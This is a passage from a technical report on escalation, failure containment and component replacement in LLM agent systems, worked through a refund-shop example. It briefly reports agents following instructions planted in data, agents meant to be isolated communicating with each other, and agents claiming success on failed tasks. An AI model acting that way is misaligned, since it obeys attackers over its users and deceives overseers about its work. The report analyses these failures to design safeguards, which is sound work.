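Better prediction would not have helped much. Another agent succeeded 57 percent of the time without interruptions, 51 percent when the critic chose when to interrupt, and 49 percent when interruptions were equally frequent but random. Interrupting did help that agent a little in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks in which it usually failed, raising its success rate from 5.8 to 8.6 percent.

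Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating p, r and d in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the intervention. The shop would need a larger pilot because its component fails on 6 percent of claims. A pilot of 50 claims would contain about three failures, too few to estimate the rescue rate.

An alarm may also detect only that a task is difficult. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore compares successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. If the shop's alarm goes off for every blurred photograph, running the component again probably won't help, but asking for a better photograph might. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and allowing each action the same number of attempts when comparing them.

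### Training on the value of help

Zhang and colleagues measured how much a system loses by predicting failure instead of the value of intervening. They replayed ALFWorld runs up to a chosen point and compared what happened when the agent continued, handed over to an expert, or quit. Among points with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46 percent of cases and quitting in 48 percent. A high predicted risk therefore meant that continuing was usually a bad idea, but it was little help in choosing between handing over and quitting.

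With the same kind of predictor and the same 26 features, changing only the prediction target from failure to the value of the intervention cut *regret* from 0.51 to 0.09. Regret is the average loss compared with the best of the three options. Recalibration did not close this kind of gap. It cut one confidence score's calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left its regret unchanged, because it rescaled the scores without changing the order of the cases.

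In a live test on 300 new tasks, controllers could hand tasks over to GPT-5.4, a stronger model. A controller that reacted to predicted failure handed over 48 percent of tasks, and 37 percent of all tasks succeeded. A controller trained on the results of interventions handed over 35 percent, and 45 percent of all tasks succeeded. Handing over every task resulted in a 40 percent success rate.

The advantage was small on two reasoning benchmarks, where the only help available was the same model checking its own answer. The live test also doesn't show how much of the gain came from better handovers and how much from quitting at the right time, which matters because the shop can't abandon a claim. The shop can still collect similar data by giving the same closed cases to the component and to staff, then comparing their answers with what later emerged about each case.

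### Passing a decision to a larger model

A small component that escalates to a larger model can do worse than it would alone. Han, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *NIOCIS*, studied a group of agents that handle computer security incidents. They trained a small model on the agents' logs to choose the next action, and sent its uncertain decisions to a large language model. On 3,875 decisions from new cases, the small model alone matched the logged action 30.7 percent of the time, and the large model alone 9.6 percent. With confidence thresholds of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.9, the combined system escalated 74, 80 and 85 percent of decisions, and matched the logged action 20.9, 19.1 and 16.5 percent of the time.

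The small model was often unsure, but in those cases the large model usually did no better. Other ways of measuring confidence recovered at most 1.8 of the 9.8 points lost at the lowest threshold. The result is weak evidence about large models in general, because this one wasn't trained on the logs and wasn't given the output of the agents' tools. A different language model that Han and colleagues trained on the logs matched 31.9 percent of the logged actions. The logged action also wasn't necessarily the best one.

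*Think Once, Act Fast* (Lai, Li and Liu, 2026) includes a similar combination among its baselines, in which a language model takes over when a small decision model's confidence falls below 0.8. On the standard ALFWorld tasks, the small model alone succeeded 46 percent of the time, the language model alone 81 percent and the combination 69 percent. On unfamiliar tasks in TextCraft, a crafting game, each model alone succeeded about 62 percent of the time, but the combination succeeded only 4 percent of the time. One possible reason is that each model had to continue work the other had begun.

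So the shop should test a larger model on the claims that the component would pass to it, which are the hardest ones. Suppose the model costs 50 cents a claim and errs on 12 percent of them, for an expected cost of 12.50 dollars a claim. That is well below the 30 dollars of letting the component decide, and it falls between the 10 dollars of a reviewer on a quiet day and the 14 dollars of an overloaded one. The component should then escalate to the larger model only when the reviewer's queue is long.

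### How often agents ask, and how people respond

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code's rate of clarifying questions more than doubles between the easiest tasks and the hardest, where it stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. Cosmic, a software vendor, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asks questions in 16.4 percent of turns and people interrupt it in 7.1 percent.

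Many of these stops differ from a refund component's escalations. In 35 percent of all the stops, Claude Code offered the user a choice between approaches. It stopped to clarify a vague request in 13 percent, to ask for missing access or credentials in 12 percent, and to seek approval in 11 percent. A Claude model sorted the stops into these categories, and the data doesn't show whether Claude Code stopped at the right moments.

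People also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users let it act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40 percent. Interruptions also rise, from 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but some users may simply be tired of approving things, and the figures don't measure how many of the agent's mistakes users miss.

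A programmer supervising one session is also in a different position from staff with a queue of strangers' claims. Controlled evidence on asking for help is scarce too, since none of the 94 records examined in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (Zhang and Chang, 2026) comes from a study of requests for help. The rise in reviewer error to 6 percent is therefore an assumption that the shop has to check. It could mix claims with known answers into the queue on quiet and busy days and compare the error rates.

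### One claim from trigger to outcome

Suppose a customer says that a 2,000-dollar laptop never arrived. The courier's record shows a delivery, but the photograph shows a different front door.

The trigger for escalation could be the component's error probability, contradictory evidence, or the price. The system should record which trigger applied so that the reviewer knows what to look at and the shop can later check which triggers are useful.

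The *recipient* needs authority as well as skill. A larger model might read the photograph as well as a person does, but the shop may not allow any model to pay out 2,000 dollars, so this claim should go to a supervisor.

The *evidence* should include the customer's words, the courier's record, the photograph and the steps the component took. If the supervisor sees only a summary that recommends denial, she may just agree with it. If she does, the rescue rate is close to zero, and the shop has paid 8 dollars for a review that rarely corrects a mistake. The shop could hide the recommendation until she has formed her own view, though reviews might take longer.

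There also needs to be a limit on how long the claim can wait. In A2A, it can stay open as "input required" if the orchestrator has to obtain the answer. But if 100 claims arrive each day and staff can handle only 80, the queue grows by 20 a day and waiting times will soon exceed any limit. The shop then has to add staff, raise the threshold or send some claims elsewhere.

If nobody answers in time, the system needs a *safe default*. Automatic denial penalizes the customer for the shop's delay, while automatic payment lets a fraudster get paid by flooding the queue and waiting. For the laptop, the system should hold the money, tell the customer about the delay and alert a second supervisor. For a 12-dollar mug, paying when the time runs out may be cheaper than any further work.

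Finally, the *outcome* has to go back to the orchestrator, which closes the claim, and to the records the component learns from. In the method Lai and colleagues propose, the system stores low-confidence decisions with their results, and a language model later uses them to write guidance for the small model. The shop could do something similar, but reviewers are sometimes wrong, so it should correct the record if a fraud comes to light months later. Escalated claims are also unusual, so unless the results of the random audit go into the training data too, the component will learn little about its high-confidence mistakes.

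### Does escalating make it an agent?

For the frozen version, "escalate" is one of three outputs, and staff set the threshold that produces it. If reviewers became slower or less accurate, it would keep escalating the same claims, so being able to escalate doesn't help it pass the test of adapting to different consequences. The learning version might then escalate less, if its training data included what reviews cost and how they turned out. The investigating version can decide whom to ask and whether another photograph would settle the matter, so it decides more of the case while it runs.

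Escalation matters more when a component has a goal, because the component can use escalation to pursue it. Suppose training penalises the learning version by 100 dollars per mistake but nothing per escalation. Its best strategy is to escalate everything, which costs the shop 10,000 dollars a day. If managers charge it 40 dollars per escalation to protect staff time, its best strategy is to decide even the claims with an error probability of 0.30 itself, and the shop pays 6,000. The right charge is 10 dollars, the real expected cost of a review.

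### Should the trigger sit inside the component?

The component often has the most information about the case, which is a good reason to let it escalate the case for review. The investigating version might detect that a customer's reply doesn't match the photograph, while an outside rule that checks only the price and the number of steps would miss this.

However, a trigger inside a language model is hard to inspect and can shift when developers change the model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models how accurate their predictions were likely to be, and estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold was 56 percent for Qwen3.5-9B and 81 percent for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, but 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for the smaller GPT-5-nano. The shop wants its component to act only above 90 percent. Replacing GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could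 sharply reduce escalations even if nobody changed the shop's rules.

Instructions only partly solve this. When a wrong answer was penalized four times as heavily as an escalation, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in 62 percent of cases. Stating the penalties raised this to 64 percent, and also letting the model reason at length raised it to 79 percent. Further training raised it to 100 percent, but only when the researchers supplied the accuracy figure. Without that figure, the model made up its own and chose correctly about 84 percent of the time. So a model can learn to apply the threshold, but it still needs a reliable estimate of its accuracy.

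*Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (Sun, 2026) separates the estimate from the rule that acts on it. In one experiment, a small language model had to schedule meetings from requests that might lack a date, a start time, a duration or a list of attendees. In Sun's design, the model judged whether the information was sufficient, and a fixed rule then either created the event or asked a question. This design succeeded in every scenario. When a single prompt left the choice to the model, success fell from 100 percent with nothing missing to 10 percent with all four details missing. A version that retried after each failure never succeeded when anything was missing.

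The separation also made a fault easier to find. With another model, Sun's design succeeded in only 75 percent of cases with one missing detail. In the main failures, the estimate was right and the rule correctly called for a question, but the question was about something the customer had already supplied. Restricting questions to the missing details raised success to 100 percent without any change to the rule.

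In another experiment, the system had to identify one of 200 people from a partial description, and could ask a question, check a candidate or go back. In the hardest scenario, one action could change both how much the system knew and whether it seemed to be on the right track. There, the explicit rule succeeded every time, while the prompted model succeeded in 35 percent of cases, even with the rule in its prompt. The experiments used small models and artificial tasks, and the scheduling experiment had only ten runs per scenario, so the size of the advantage may differ for refunds.

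Signals from outside the component can also replace its stated confidence. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, a controller that used only indicators from the workflow matched the full controller for four of the five models and beat it for the fifth. For refunds, such indicators might include a missing order record, two sources that disagree or a third request for the same photograph.

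The shop could therefore have the component report its estimate and any reason for doubt, and have a small outside program apply the threshold. The program would also escalate every claim above a set price and pick the random audit. The component could request a review but not cancel one. If it requested more reviews than staff could handle, the program would give staff the claims where a review was worth most and send the others to the larger model. When developers replace the component, they can keep the threshold but have to measure the new component's error probabilities before the shop can rely on it.

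## Keeping one component's failure from spreading

Escalation helps with claims the component classifies with low confidence, but a component can also be wrong with high confidence because something else has broken. Suppose the shop's order database starts storing the time since delivery in hours instead of days. A mug that arrived five days ago now has the value 120, which the frozen classifier processes as 120 days. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, so the classifier denies nearly every claim.

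On a normal day, about 400 of the 1,000 claims are honest. By evening, the letter writer has sent refusals to most of those 400 customers, although it is working correctly. These customers' appeals fill the staff's queue. If the shop uses the learning version, that night's training data will include many upheld appeals with values like 120, so the classifier may start approving claims that really are four months old, even after engineers have repaired the database.

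*Failure isolation* means keeping a fault in one component from damaging the others. The unit fault is hard to contain because no program crashes and every answer is in the right format.

### The classical case for modules

A long chain of steps can fail often even when each step is reliable. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently 98 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 67 percent of the time (0.98²⁰).

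In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon used a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, to explain how modules help. Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. Whenever a watchmaker answers, the piece he is working on falls apart. Tempus assembles all 1,000 parts in one go. Hora first makes stable pieces of ten parts, then joins these in tens to make larger pieces, and finally joins ten of the larger pieces into a watch, for a total of 111 small assemblies.

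Suppose the phone interrupts with probability 0.01 each time a watchmaker adds a part. Hora completes an assembly with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Tempus completes a watch with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about once in 23,000 attempts. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora, which is a little rough because it compares only the work lost in each interruption. If we count every part added, Tempus needs about 2.3 million additions per watch and Hora about 1,170, so the ratio is closer to 2,000.

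Checking each step can limit the damage from a failure in the 20-step task, as stable pieces do for Hora. If the check catches every failed step and the system retries that step once, a step fails only 0.02², or 0.04 percent, of the time, and the task succeeds in over 99 percent of runs. If the check catches only half of the failures, the task succeeds in about 81 percent of runs. The watchmakers don't have this problem because they can see when a watch has fallen apart. The argument for modules is therefore strongest for faults that are easy to detect.

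Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those inside them. His example was a building in which thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The cubicles in one room soon reach the same temperature, while heat passes slowly between rooms. In the short run each room behaves almost independently, and in the long run only its average temperature affects the others. Weak interactions can still add up, as they did with the classifier and letter writer, which hardly affected each other on any one day but together doubled wrongful denials.

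David Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) compares two ways to divide a program that produces an index into modules. In the first, each processing step has its own module, so several modules rely on the format of the stored text. In the second, each module hides a design decision that is likely to change, so a new storage format affects only one module. This is called *information hiding*. In the shop, the order lookup could hide how the database stores time and always return days. When engineers switched the database to hours, they would have to correct only the lookup, and the classifier would never receive the value 120.

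Joe Armstrong's doctoral thesis, *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors* (2003), assumes that some faults will occur despite precautions. Armstrong helped create Erlang, a programming language first used for telephone equipment. Erlang programs consist of many processes that share no memory and communicate only by messages. A process that meets an error it can't handle should stop instead of trying to continue. Another process, its *supervisor*, detects this and restarts it in a known good state. If restarts become too frequent, the supervisor stops too, and the supervisor above it handles the problem.

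*Restarting* works well for crashes, and systems without any such arrangement can do very badly. *PANDA* (2026) made at least one agent crash during every task. The three existing multi-agent systems it tested completed no tasks, while PANDA, which can replace a failed agent, stayed highly accurate. One of the other systems didn't detect a crash until the subtask timed out.

However, restarting the refund classifier doesn't fix the unit fault, because the next claim still has the wrong value. A restart can also cause damage. In a test reported in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026), a language model that repaired servers without safeguards responded to a memory leak with an aggressive restart, and the effects spread through three services that depended on the restarted one.

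### What each safeguard stops

**Separate state** stops one component from corrupting another's memory. If the refund component and the letter writer keep separate notes, a false note about a customer stays with the component that wrote it unless that component sends it on. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) also recommends keeping temporary working notes apart from lasting records and storing each lasting record's source. For the learning version, the shop could keep each day's outcomes in a separate file for a few days before adding them to the training data. If engineers found the unit fault on Wednesday, they could then delete Tuesday's file before the classifier learned from it.

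Limited permissions stop forbidden actions, whatever led the component to attempt them. They work best before an action starts. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, simulated 1,000 trials of a separate layer that supervises robots. The layer blocked 96.2 percent of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed after an action had begun, the robot continued unsafely in 22.2 percent of cases with the layer and in every case without it. Permissions do not prevent the unit fault, because the component is allowed to deny claims.

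**Checking inputs and outputs** stops malformed data. A basic check confirms that the time since delivery is a whole number and that the answer is one of three words. Nowaczyk points out that these checks also help locate faults, because if a planner produces a nonexistent action that doesn't fit the required format, the next component rejects it.

The value 120 passes a format check, so the shop also needs to check what the value means. It could include the unit in the message, so that "120 hours" and "120 days" are different inputs, or it could compare the day's values with those of previous weeks. If the median claim usually arrives six days after delivery, a median of 144 should stop the component.

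**Time and spending limits** stop runaway work. In *Agents of Chaos*, about 20 researchers spent two weeks testing agents with real email accounts, and found some that kept looping for nine days, as Nageswaran recounts in *AI does not know what it doesn’t know*. If the investigating version made a 2-cent call every five seconds for nine days, one claim would cost about 3,100 dollars. A limit of 30 calls would cap the cost at 60 cents.

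The limit should apply to total calls, because a check for exact repetition alone would miss most repeated tool use. In the experiments of *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents reacted to a fault by calling one tool at least three times in a row in 12.5 to 22.2 percent of trials, depending on the fault. They repeated exactly the same call in under 2 percent of trials. Usually they changed the arguments and tried again, which is often sensible.

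Retries also multiply across components. If the orchestrator tries the refund component three times, the component tries the order lookup three times for each attempt, and the lookup tries the database three times, one claim can produce 27 database queries. The extra queries arrive when the database is already failing. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from its guide to running large services, describes how an overloaded server crashes and its work moves to the others, which may then crash too. Suppose four servers share 1,000 queries a minute and each can handle 300. Each gets 250, but if one crashes, the other three get about 333 each and will probably fail too. To limit this extra load, the shop should allow retries at only one level and set a budget for the claim as a whole.

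A **circuit breaker** stops calls to a component after a set number of failures. The orchestrator then sends the component's work elsewhere, perhaps to staff. After a pause, it makes a trial call to the component and resumes normal use if the call succeeds.

A breaker can detect the unit fault by counting approvals rather than error messages, since "deny" isn't an error. The component normally approves about 40 percent of claims, or 20 in every 50. If the breaker trips whenever a batch of 50 contains fewer than eight approvals, chance alone will trip it about once in 16,000 batches, or once in two years at 20 batches a day. The unit fault would trip it within about 100 claims, after the component had refused about 40 honest customers instead of almost 400.

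The shop can save those 40 customers too by holding refusal letters for three hours. A hundred claims take about two and a half hours to arrive, so the system would have time to cancel the letters. In engineering terms, the delay loosens the *coupling* between the two components. Charles Perrow, who studied the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, argued that serious failures are normal in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and Nageswaran applies this argument to AI agents. Customers would probably accept a three-hour wait for a refusal, but a component that has to block a fraudulent payment within seconds can't wait that long.

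### Undoing the damage

**Rollback** limits the damage from faults that the other safeguards catch late. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines it as returning to an earlier checkpoint and taking compensating actions for effects that have already occurred. For the unit fault, the shop would restore the previous classifier, reopen the denied claims, and apologise to any customers who had already been refused.

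Some actions can't be undone when a later step fails. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a refund in which the customer lookup and payment succeed but the confirmation email fails. The system can't take the payment back, so it should let the payment stand and notify the customer another way, such as by text message. If it restarts the whole case, it may pay the customer twice, and if it stops, the customer is left with an unexplained payment. In the paper's comparison, a popular framework could stop this way and still report success.

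It is therefore better to hold back effects until the system has checked them. *Cordon* (2026) records what a group of an agent's tool calls would do and applies the changes only if the whole group passes. Cancelling a group took a median of about 4 milliseconds. Asking a person to approve every group added 22.7 percent to the average task time.

A component that works in a loop has to undo its memory of the failure as well. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models an agent that keeps its failed attempt in view when it tries again. Let p₀ be its chance of success with a clean start, p₁ its lower chance when an earlier failure is still in its context, and δ the acceptable risk of never succeeding. With clean restarts, the number of attempts needed is

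log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − p₀)), rounded up

Without them, it is

1 + log((1 − p₀)/δ) / log(1/(1 − p₁)), with the fraction rounded up

If p₀ = 0.7, p₁ = 0.3 and δ = 0.01, clean restarts need 4 attempts and contaminated retries need 11. As p₁ approaches zero, the number of contaminated retries needed grows without limit. The model is simple, and in practice a failed attempt can be informative, for example if it shows that an order number is wrong. But *AgentRewind* (2026), which rewinds both the files an agent has changed and the agent's own context, raised success rates in all three harnesses tested. *AgentRewind* suggests that abandoned actions and conclusions can interfere with later decisions if they stay in the context.

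Stopping the faulty component is often not enough, because other components may already have used its output. *Airlock* (2026) injected faulty content into 42 runs of a multi-agent system built on A2A. Cancelling the faulty agent prevented all harmful effects in only 12 runs, and blocking its output did so in none. Every harmful effect that still occurred came from another agent that had used the faulty content before the alert. Cancelling the entire workflow always contained the fault but lost all the work at risk.

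Airlock's own method contained the fault in all 42 runs. Depending on the version, it kept a median of 83 or 100 percent of the work at risk without redoing it, though the difference between versions could be due to chance. These figures come from the system's developers, who chose the faults. They still show that containment alone is a poor measure of success, because a system can contain every fault by discarding all the work.

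A2A did badly in this test because it tracks each agent's tasks separately and keeps no record of which agents used which data. The shop needs such a record for the unit fault so that it can list every decision based on a wrong value, every letter based on those decisions, and the training run that used them. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) used dependencies of this kind to repair agents with false memories. This method recovered 85.3 percent of cases, compared with 77.3 percent when a language model judged what to repair, and used less than half the tokens (units of text processed). With one underlying model, however, the two methods recovered almost the same share.

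### Why modules fail together

A second check is much less useful if it has the same weaknesses as the first. Suppose the shop uses two checks on refunds, and each misses 100 of every 1,000 bad ones. If the misses are independent, the second check misses a tenth of the 100 that get past the first, so 10 get past both, whereas all 100 would if both checks missed the same refunds.

Now suppose half of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as a type of forged photograph that neither can detect. Those 50 refunds get past both checks. Each check also misses 50 of the other 950 for unrelated reasons, and about 3 of these get past both by coincidence. The total is about 53, or roughly 5 percent. Adding a third check with the same weakness would lower the total only to about 50. A third check without that weakness would lower it to about 11, even if it independently missed 20 percent of the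 refunds, twice as many as either of the others.

Modules built on the same base model are likely to share causes of failure. The shop might call one copy of a language model the "assessor" and another the "auditor", but both learned from the same text and may misread the same photograph. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) describes a way to measure how errors spread between such roles. The researchers ran a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator on the same model, with different instructions and separate contexts. They gave false information only to the planner and recorded which later agents repeated it. The shop could run the same test, then switch the validator to another model and see whether it catches more errors.

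Components can also fail together because they rely on the same provider. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system of research agents answered 1,266 questions using the live web, and 634 of the tasks given to subagents failed. Most of these failures came from outside providers and only 5 percent from the agents themselves, so dividing the work among more agents on the same provider wouldn't have made their failures independent. Accuracy was 76 percent in cases where no subagent had a failed task and 48 percent where at least five did, although harder questions may explain part of the gap.

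Machine learning creates a less visible connection. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google describe *entanglement*, or "changing anything changes everything". A trained model mixes its inputs, so a change in one can alter how the model uses all the others. Suppose the refund component has learned to deny refunds when a supplier's fraud score is above 0.5. The supplier improves the score so that it ranks customers more accurately, but honest customers who used to get about 0.4 now get 0.6. The refund component would start refusing them, even though the score had become more accurate.

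This is a serious objection to applying Parnas's principle to learned components. An interface can hide the supplier's code, but the refund component still depends on the statistical pattern of the scores, which the supplier will probably change without notice. Sculley and colleagues also warn about *undeclared consumers*, which use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. If the marketing department secretly offers vouchers to customers with high refund scores, the people who adjust those scores won't expect the voucher budget to change.

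Language models add another problem because they receive instructions and data as the same kind of text. According to SoylentNews's summary of *Agents of Chaos*, the agents treated both alike. If the refund component copies an instruction hidden in a customer's message into a summary, the next component may follow it, even though both components worked as designed. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), which tested 16 models, agents followed planted instructions in 11.1 percent of the runs that contained them.

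The frozen version is safer here because it can send only one of three words, so its output can't contain an instruction. The investigating version could have a similarly narrow output if the shop stored its explanation where staff could read it but no other model could. The letter writer would then know less about each case and would probably write vaguer letters.

Components designed to be isolated may still be able to communicate. Senior Executive recounts an August 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on a July incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that agents meant to work in isolation had communicated with each other. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* draws the lesson that a boundary has to cover every system that receives, trusts or acts on an agent's output.

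### What goes wrong in practice

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues studied seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted their failures into 14 types. According to Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, the systems failed in 41 to 87 percent of cases. Those systems are now old, so the rates matter less than the types. Hugging Face's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* explains the three categories into which the types fall:

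- *System design.* An agent repeats steps, loses the conversation history or doesn't know when to stop.
- *Misalignment between agents.* One agent makes an assumption when it should have asked, or drifts away from the task.
- *Verification.* The system stops too early, or confirms a success that didn't happen.

The safeguards in this section cover these categories unevenly. A limit on calls stops repeated steps whatever the cause, but it doesn't help when a component misinterprets "120" as days. Meiklejohn considers failures between agents the hardest to fix. Developers can correct many design problems by rewriting the agents' instructions, but an agent that can't identify what information another agent needs requires a structural change.

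*OrchestraBench* (2026) injected five of these types into a chain of arithmetic steps run by Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 30 runs for each type. When a tool failed, the agent did the calculation by hand and always recovered. When the instructions for a step were ambiguous, it still got the final answer right in 30 percent of runs. When the fault was false information in its context, conflicting outputs or a premature action, it never recovered, and the error reached every later step. The fault types ranked in the same order in a loan-approval task, though the rates differed. The faults were injected through the prompt, so they may be harder to recover from than natural ones, but the result fits the watchmaker calculation because the agent repaired the fault it could see.

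*MASIF* (2026) reports that hidden faults also cause failures. The researchers took recorded runs that contained an unnoticed mistake and continued each from that point twice, once with the mistake and once with a correction. They included the uncorrected version because a failed run sometimes succeeds on a second try by luck. In four of the seven configurations they tested, substantially more failed runs succeeded with the correction than without it. In the other three, correcting a single mistake may not have been enough.

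Faults can also combine. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* compared ordinary tasks with versions that contained several hazards at once, such as planted instructions and faulty tools. Agents caused unintended side effects in 1.5 percent of ordinary runs and 20 percent of hazardous ones. Of the failures in the hazardous runs, 18.9 percent didn't appear when the agents faced the same hazards one at a time. Fewer than 1 percent of runs reached the 70-step limit, and in most runs that ended in the wrong state, the agent reported success. Testing safeguards separately and relying on the component to report trouble will therefore miss many failures.

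The evidence for safeguards is encouraging, but much of it comes from the people who propose them. For *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) collected 150 incident reports, then tested remedies by injecting faults. Circuit breakers cut the spread of failures by 89 percent, isolating components cut the extent of the damage by 64 percent, and checks on outputs caught 73 percent of silent declines in quality before they affected users.

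### Contained faults and relocated faults

Modularity contains a fault well when a simple program can detect it without understanding refunds. Such faults include crashes, endless loops, excessive spending, malformed answers and forbidden payments. Keeping each component's state separate also helps, since a component can't corrupt a file it can't write to. The shop can add these protections even around a language model whose inner workings nobody understands.

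Dividing a system into components doesn't remove a wrong answer in the right format, and the next component has less information with which to notice it. The same is true of a field that two teams interpret differently, a score that has been improved but no longer suits whatever uses it, or a sentence that one component treats as data and another as an instruction. These faults move to the interfaces, where the shop can record values, state units and compare today's figures with last week's. That can be an improvement, but only if someone does these things.

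Each extra component also adds interfaces. Three components that all exchange messages with each other have 3 connections, and six have 15. If all messages go through an orchestrator instead, six components need only 6 connections, but a fault in the orchestrator can then affect all six. The boundaries of Drexler's services need the same attention. If an outside supplier runs the refund component, the shop can stop sending it claims but probably can't restore its earlier state. Reid and colleagues make the general point that an organisation that governs every agent in a system can act on the whole system, but can no longer do so once other organisations' agents join.

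Failures with a shared cause are the worst case, because splitting a system into modules only makes the shared cause harder to see. Two components with different names and teams look independent, so the shop may trust a refund more because both approved it. The shop can estimate from its audits how much their errors overlap. If each of two checks misses 10 percent of known bad refunds, independent errors would lead both to miss the same refund about 1 percent of the time. If both miss the same 4 percent, their errors are far from independent, and adding a third check of the same kind would waste money.

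Engineers could test these safeguards by changing days to hours in a complete copy of the refund system, without telling the people who monitor it, and counting the wrong refusals, letters sent and training records affected before anything stops the fault. They should repeat the test with a crashed lookup, which should be an easy case, and with both faults together. Running the same tests on a version with fewer components would show whether the divisions contain faults or only make them harder to find.

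## Replacing a component and judging the result

The boundaries that contain a fault also let the shop replace its refund component with one that is cheaper, faster or from a supplier with better terms. The shop can also repair one part at a time. Sun did this by restricting a scheduling assistant's questions, which fixed its failures without changing the rest of the system. But a replacement is safe only if it preserves everything the rest of the system relies on, which includes more than the format of the component's answers.

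### What a replacement has to keep

Suppose the old component escalates 100 of the day's 1,000 claims and makes 30 mistakes on the other 900, denying 12 honest customers and approving 18 false claims. A new component also escalates 100 claims and makes 30 mistakes, but 25 of them are wrongful denials. Both components decide 96.7 percent of their 900 claims correctly, but the new one denies about twice as many honest customers, whose appeals go to staff who planned for half that number.

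A second candidate escalates 200 claims and makes 16 mistakes on the other 800, an accuracy of 98 percent. The longer queue raises the reviewers' error rate from 2 to 6 percent, as in the earlier example, so they make 12 mistakes instead of 2. At 100 dollars a mistake and 8 dollars a review, the daily cost rises from 4,000 dollars to 4,400, even though the component is more accurate.

The 98 percent is also misleading because this component leaves more of the hard claims to staff. Zhang and Chang found a similar problem in a published comparison of two ways to shortlist tools for an agent. When the right tool was on the shortlist, the agent chose it more often with the new method (93.1 against 87.1 percent). But over all requests, the agent was less accurate with the new method (71.7 against 73.3 percent). The two methods shortlisted the right tool for different requests, so the first pair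 of figures compared different sets of cases.

Other learned parts can depend on the old component's scores as well, through the entanglement described earlier.

### Whether it helps, and why

Zhang and Chang ask two questions about any replacement: (A) does it improve the result of the whole task, and (B) are better decisions by the component the reason? A yes to A is enough for the shop to adopt a new component, but it also needs to answer B to decide what to work on next. If the gain came from the clearer case files that reviewers started to receive at the same time, money spent on a better classifier would be wasted.

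For their review, Zhang and Chang searched the literature in late September 2026 and mapped 348 studies in which researchers replaced a separable decision component in a language-model agent. The largest groups covered components that select tools or other options (84 studies), route work to models (56) and monitor a run in order to intervene (49). Of the 348 studies, 222 measured the quality of the component's own decisions, and 142 of those also measured task results. Both measurements are common, but they often don't come from the same comparison.

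The closer analysis covers 94 records from 42 studies. A record is usually one comparison between a replacement and what it replaced.

| Kind of record | Number | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Task comparison that researchers ran in full | 33 | Whether the replacement helped with that task |
| Comparison on a narrower measure, or on replayed or simulated runs | 49 | Whether the component did better in that limited sense |
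| Diagnostic figures without a common comparison | 12 | Where a problem might lie |

Only 14 of the 33 task comparisons report an interval or a statistical test for the difference itself. Nine of these favour the replacement and one favours the old component. Three are inconclusive, and one shows that performance did not drop by more than a margin set in advance. The other 19 comparisons give only point estimates, and 13 of them favour the replacement.

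The evidence on question B is thinner. In 15 of the 33 comparisons, researchers changed more than the decision rule. Only nine document that the response policy (what the system does after the component's decision) stayed the same. Those nine come from four studies, and only three of them also report uncertainty for the difference. Some kinds of decision have almost no evidence. For example, none of the 12 records on whether an agent should call a tool at all includes a full task comparison.

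Zhang and Chang warn that they chose the records purposively, so the counts describe their collection and not the field. They added 30 of the 94 to check particular claims in drafts of the review, which risks circularity. It would be wrong to conclude from these counts that nine in 14 replacements succeed. Most of the 348 studies are preprints, language models did much of the coding, and no second human coder judged the individual records.

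### Splitting a gain between rule and response

Let μ(d, r) be the average task success with decision rule d and response policy r, where 0 means old and 1 means new. The gain from changing both is

μ(d₁, r₁) − μ(d₀, r₀)

Zhang and Chang add and subtract the success of a mixed system that has the old rule and the new response, μ(d₀, r₁). The gain then splits into two parts:

[μ(d₁, r₁) − μ(d₀, r₁)] + [μ(d₀, r₁) − μ(d₀, r₀)]

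The first bracket is the rule effect under the new response, and the second is the response effect under the old rule.

Suppose the shop counts its handling of a disputed delivery as a success if the customer gets the right answer within two days. The old rule escalates disputes based on price, and the new one escalates them based on contradictory evidence. The old response to an escalation gives the reviewer a short summary, while the new one gives her the original documents and a list of checks she could still make.

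| | Old response | New response |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| New rule | 0.61 | 0.71 |

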